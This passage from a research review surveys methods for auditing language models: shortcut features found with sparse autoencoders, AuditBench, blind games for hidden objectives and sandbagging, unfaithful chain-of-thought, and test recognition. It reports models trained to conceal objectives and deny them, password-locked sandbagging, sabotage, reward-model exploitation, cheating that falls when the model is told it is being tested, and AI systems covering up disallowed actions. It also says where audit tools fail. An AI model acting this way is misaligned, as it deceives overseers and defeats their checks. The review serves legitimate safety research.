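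An ordinary test uses new prompts from the same sources as the training data. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC (the chance that a malicious prompt gets a higher score than a harmless one) fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop, because the omitted dataset can contain a kind of attack that the others lack.

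To find features tied to particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The classifier gives each feature a weight, and Fomin measured how much of it survives when a dataset is missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

$w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If a weight of 2 stays near 2 whichever dataset is missing, its retention is close to 1. If it drops to 0.06 without one of them, its retention is 0.03, even if removing any other dataset barely changes the weight. A negative value means the feature switched from indicating one label to the other.

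Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had retention below 0.5, and Fomin flagged these as shortcuts. Six of the 14 were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so comparing frequencies alone would have classed them as useful. The number flagged would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Almost all the password attacks come from one dataset, Mosscap, which accounts for six of the flagged features. Without Mosscap, a feature that correctly recognizes password requests would lose weight, and so would one that only recognizes Mosscap's standard wording. The formula can't distinguish these two kinds of feature, but a behavioral test could do so by putting harmless questions in Mosscap's wording and password requests in other wording.

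Removing the 14 features changed the average AUC on datasets with both kinds of prompt by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensate and explicitly doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the drop on missing datasets.

### A search also starts from a hypothesis

A challenge set such as HANS requires someone to suspect a particular rule. A search requires only a broader assumption about the form the cue will take. SpRAy assumes the cue leaves similar marks on many heatmaps, Friedman and colleagues assume a grammar can express it, and Fomin assumes it belongs to particular datasets. A search will miss a cue that takes another form, just as a model can pass HANS and still rely on negation.

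The evidence is also stronger for some shortcuts than for others. Lapuschkin and colleagues had convincing evidence that the padding around aeroplanes was a shortcut only after they changed it and the output changed too. The leaky phrases and dataset-specific features looked just as suspicious, but removing them made little difference to overall performance. Those candidates still need a test that edits individual inputs, such as by adding "claimant failed to" to a summary without changing the facts, and counts how often the prediction changes.

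## Hidden behaviors in large language models: audits with and without internal access

An auditor of a general-purpose chat model often looks for a tendency, such as flattering users or slanting policy advice, instead of a word. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have 14 such behaviors, some of which closely resemble shortcuts. For example, one kind of model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The cue is the user's employer. An auditor can show that the output depends on it with a paired test, submitting the same essay with and without a line saying that the writer works at Anthropic and comparing the feedback.

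Another kind of model flatters everyone. This differs from a shortcut because no particular part of the input triggers the flattery, so the auditor has nothing to remove or replace. The auditor also has no correct label, as there is for an NLI pair, to use in judging how much praise is too much.

The auditor therefore needs another standard. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests whether a model's answers differ statistically from those of comparable models. The result depends on the choice of comparison models, since a model that flatters users won't stand out if the others do too. Like a challenge set, the method can confirm a suspected behavior within a chosen subject area, but it doesn't search for unknown ones.

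### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues held a blind contest to test whether auditors could discover a tendency that nobody had described to them. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed the graders would score highly.

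Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had learned its behavior. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found its hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

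This result suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show that internal access was the reason the winning teams succeeded. Those teams had both the weights and the data, and the data included documents describing the flaws. Only one team had less access, so a difference in skill could also explain the outcome. A clearer comparison would give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

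People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this problem by using AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective.

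In one run, an agent combined the two approaches. It used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by prompting the model. Mudrakarta and colleagues had similarly used word scores to suggest edits, which they then tested. The agents may succeed less often on other models, because Anthropic developed and evaluated them on the same model.

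### The same investigator with different tools

To compare tools more broadly, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each of the 14 behaviors into some models using 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into others using 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

The models then tended to admit the behavior when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways. One used examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the other also penalized confessions. With two ways of training each behavior and two ways of training against confession, there are four versions of every behavior.

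The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could chat with the target and, except in the baseline condition, had one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the target's hidden behavior. The investigator made 16 attempts on each target with each tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

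| Tool added to ordinary chat | Internal access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the target continue raw text, many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Have the target write the user's messages, many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Fix the opening words of the target's reply, many prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
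| Steer the target toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

There were five internal tools in all. Two of them steer the target, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activations as it writes. One of these directions represents honesty and the other comes from replies that begin like confessions. The other three read the activations:

- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features.
- A logit lens treats the activations at a middle layer as if they came from the last one, and shows which words the model would then predict.
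- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.

Internal tools helped most on target models that were trained on documents and taught not to confess only through examples, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on targets trained on conversations and taught not to confess in the same way. On targets that had also been penalized for confessing, internal tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points after training on documents and 3.8 after training on conversations.

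Over all 56 targets, these differences nearly cancel out, so the five tools did about as well on average as chat alone. Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor result. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. The other four tools averaged about three points above chat alone.

The three best tools in the table don't need internal access, but this doesn't prove that looking inside a model is less useful. All three rely on a helper model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, based on any hint from the investigator. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. The three tools that read activations always analyzed the same 50 general prompts, even if the investigator already suspected something more specific. A model that changes its behavior only for Anthropic's researchers may do nothing unusual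 on those prompts, and none of the internal tools helped to find that behavior. A fairer comparison would let the helper choose prompts for the internal tools too.

The best tool, which had targets continue raw text, worked much better on the half of the targets that were trained on documents. With it, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. The overall rate was 58.0%, so success on the other targets must have averaged only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may simply write more of them. A tendency that develops by accident usually has no such documents, so the tool may be much less useful on an ordinary model.

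Raw-text continuation also requires more control over the prompt than a chat window offers. An outside auditor may therefore lack both the internal tools and the best input-output tools, and get results closer to the 35.5% baseline.

Evidence was also easier to find than to interpret correctly. Some targets write code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. For one of these, the sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and puzzles. Another target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The conversation summaries described this growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to flatter. The graduate students who saw ten influential film reviews similarly struggled to spot what the reviews had in common.

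Internal access helped more when the hidden behavior was a bias against regulating AI. Using chat alone, the investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs on one target, and adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. The autoencoder's features about governance and regulation led the investigator to ask about specific policies. But with two of the input-output tools, the investigator found the same bias in 15 runs, so internal access was not necessary. A stronger investigator might make better use of both kinds of evidence.

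### Audits that include harmless models

Every target in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark does not penalize an investigator that always suspects something. This matters because heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' blinded image study gave false alarms, marking a planted tag even when the model ignored it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a contest run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The organizers could use the password to check the answers, because it proves that a sandbagging model can do better. Another team had 160 person-hours to find these two models without knowing the password.

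The auditors read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to check the models' activations for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would get on average.

The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the two sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to decide when to trust them. Fine-tuning each model on a single correct answer to a test question was the most effective method. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to someone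 who only wants to know what a model can do, because they can use the higher score in either case.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result. A person working with an automated agent examined five models and identified all three that would sabotage Anthropic, without flagging the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which probably explains much of the difference. Both contests are too small to give reliable error rates, and Taylor and colleagues warn against calculating them from their ten models, five of which came from a practice round.

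### Asking the model for its reasons

Unlike BERT, a reasoning model generates a chain of thought before it answers, so an auditor can check whether the chain of thought includes a cue that influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

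*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates from a similar test of 12 reasoning models. The models named the hint in 69.7% of the answers it had influenced, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two tests used different models, and the rates in *Lie to Me* also depend on which grader decides whether the text acknowledges the hint, so the higher rates do not establish that reasoning models have become more likely to disclose hints.

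In both experiments, comparing the answers is an ordinary behavioral test, which shows that the output depends on the hint. The written reasoning is also part of the output, so the auditor can read it without internal access, but it is a different kind of evidence because it supposedly describes how the model reached its answer. Reasoning that mentions the hint gives the auditor a useful lead that word scores might not provide. However, the hint may have decided the answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, as happened in most of the cases that Chen and colleagues counted.

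A model's mention of the professor's opinion doesn't prove that the opinion affected its answer either, because the model might have given the same answer without it. The auditor still has to remove the opinion from the prompt and ask again.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without inserted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines it on ordinary benchmark questions and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For instance, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the same question with the rivers reversed.

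Such inconsistencies show that a model's explanation is incomplete or wrong, but they don't show what happened inside the model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally.

Even so, audits without internal access may depend heavily on what models write. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases and an AI auditor that tried to identify those biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more successful the auditor was without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). A strong bias might cause both, since it could be easier to notice in the model's answers and more likely to appear in its reasoning.

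In that study, how much internal tools helped depended on the bias. All three tools the auditor tried helped with racial bias, but steering lowered the auditor's score for recovering age bias by 0.21. As in AuditBench, an overall ranking of tools would hide large differences between targets.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve, so an auditor who relies on it may miss more of what affects the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

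### Models that recognize a test

Large language models can often tell that they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside a test. This was not a concern when BERT failed on HANS. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, more test prompts of the same kind won't reveal the problem, which is a serious objection to purely behavioral audits. But recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. A prompt's resemblance to a test is a possible cue, and the auditor has to show that the output depends on it, just as they would for the word "not" in a hypothesis.

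*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence only that the information is present. In all six models studied, a probe at the best layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The probe could even be detecting a difference in style or subject between the two sets, much as Fomin's classifiers could recognize which dataset a prompt came from.

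*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated on a task with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

The line changed Fable 5.1's cheating only slightly, so it is unlikely that adding just any line would disrupt cheating, though a neutral line given to Fable 5.2 would have been a better control. On this task, an audit that told Fable 5.2 it was being tested would greatly underestimate how often it cheats. The result is weaker evidence about what happens when the model only suspects a test. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and chose the line because it had seemed the most informative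 of several changes tried on earlier models.

Other researchers have found smaller effects from test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The paper still calls test recognition the blind spot of any behavioral instrument, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

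Anthropic uses internal tools to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal states, and a judge assigns a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect test awareness to a specific choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

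Cheema objects that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or it might go along with one because it believes nobody can get hurt. Both cases would count toward the 43%, but an auditor should draw opposite conclusions. The score also depends on another model's interpretation of the readouts, whereas peralice's comparison changed the prompt and counted the results.

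Researchers can measure the effect from inside the model by steering it, which means adjusting its activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then steered it to behave during a test as it did with real users. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites related work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example and notes that simple steering methods did better than complex ones.

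These experiments use internal access to improve a behavioral test, without fully explaining how the model works. The auditor still observes the model's behavior, but first tries to remove its awareness of being observed. Hua and colleagues could check that this had worked because they knew how their model behaved with real users. With an ordinary model, an auditor can't be sure that steering has removed all of this awareness, or that it has changed nothing else. Steering the model by the same amount in an unrelated direction would help separate these effects.

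### Internal tools in current audits

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on practical problems where it can measure progress. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change in Anthropic's interpretability team, with more emphasis on work that could improve safety within 18 months.

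Anthropic already runs production monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A readable description of a model's activations can be wrong, just as a plausible list of important words can be. Researchers can check attribution methods against planted shortcuts, and AuditBench similarly tests audits against planted behaviors. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely during training, so good results on planted behaviors may not carry over to the models that most need an audit.

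Demand for internal evidence is growing anyway. Lindsey reports that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time or what in the situation influenced it. Investigators can test what influenced the model by replaying the incident with part of the situation changed. They have only the model's written reasoning and its activations to determine what it represented when it acted.
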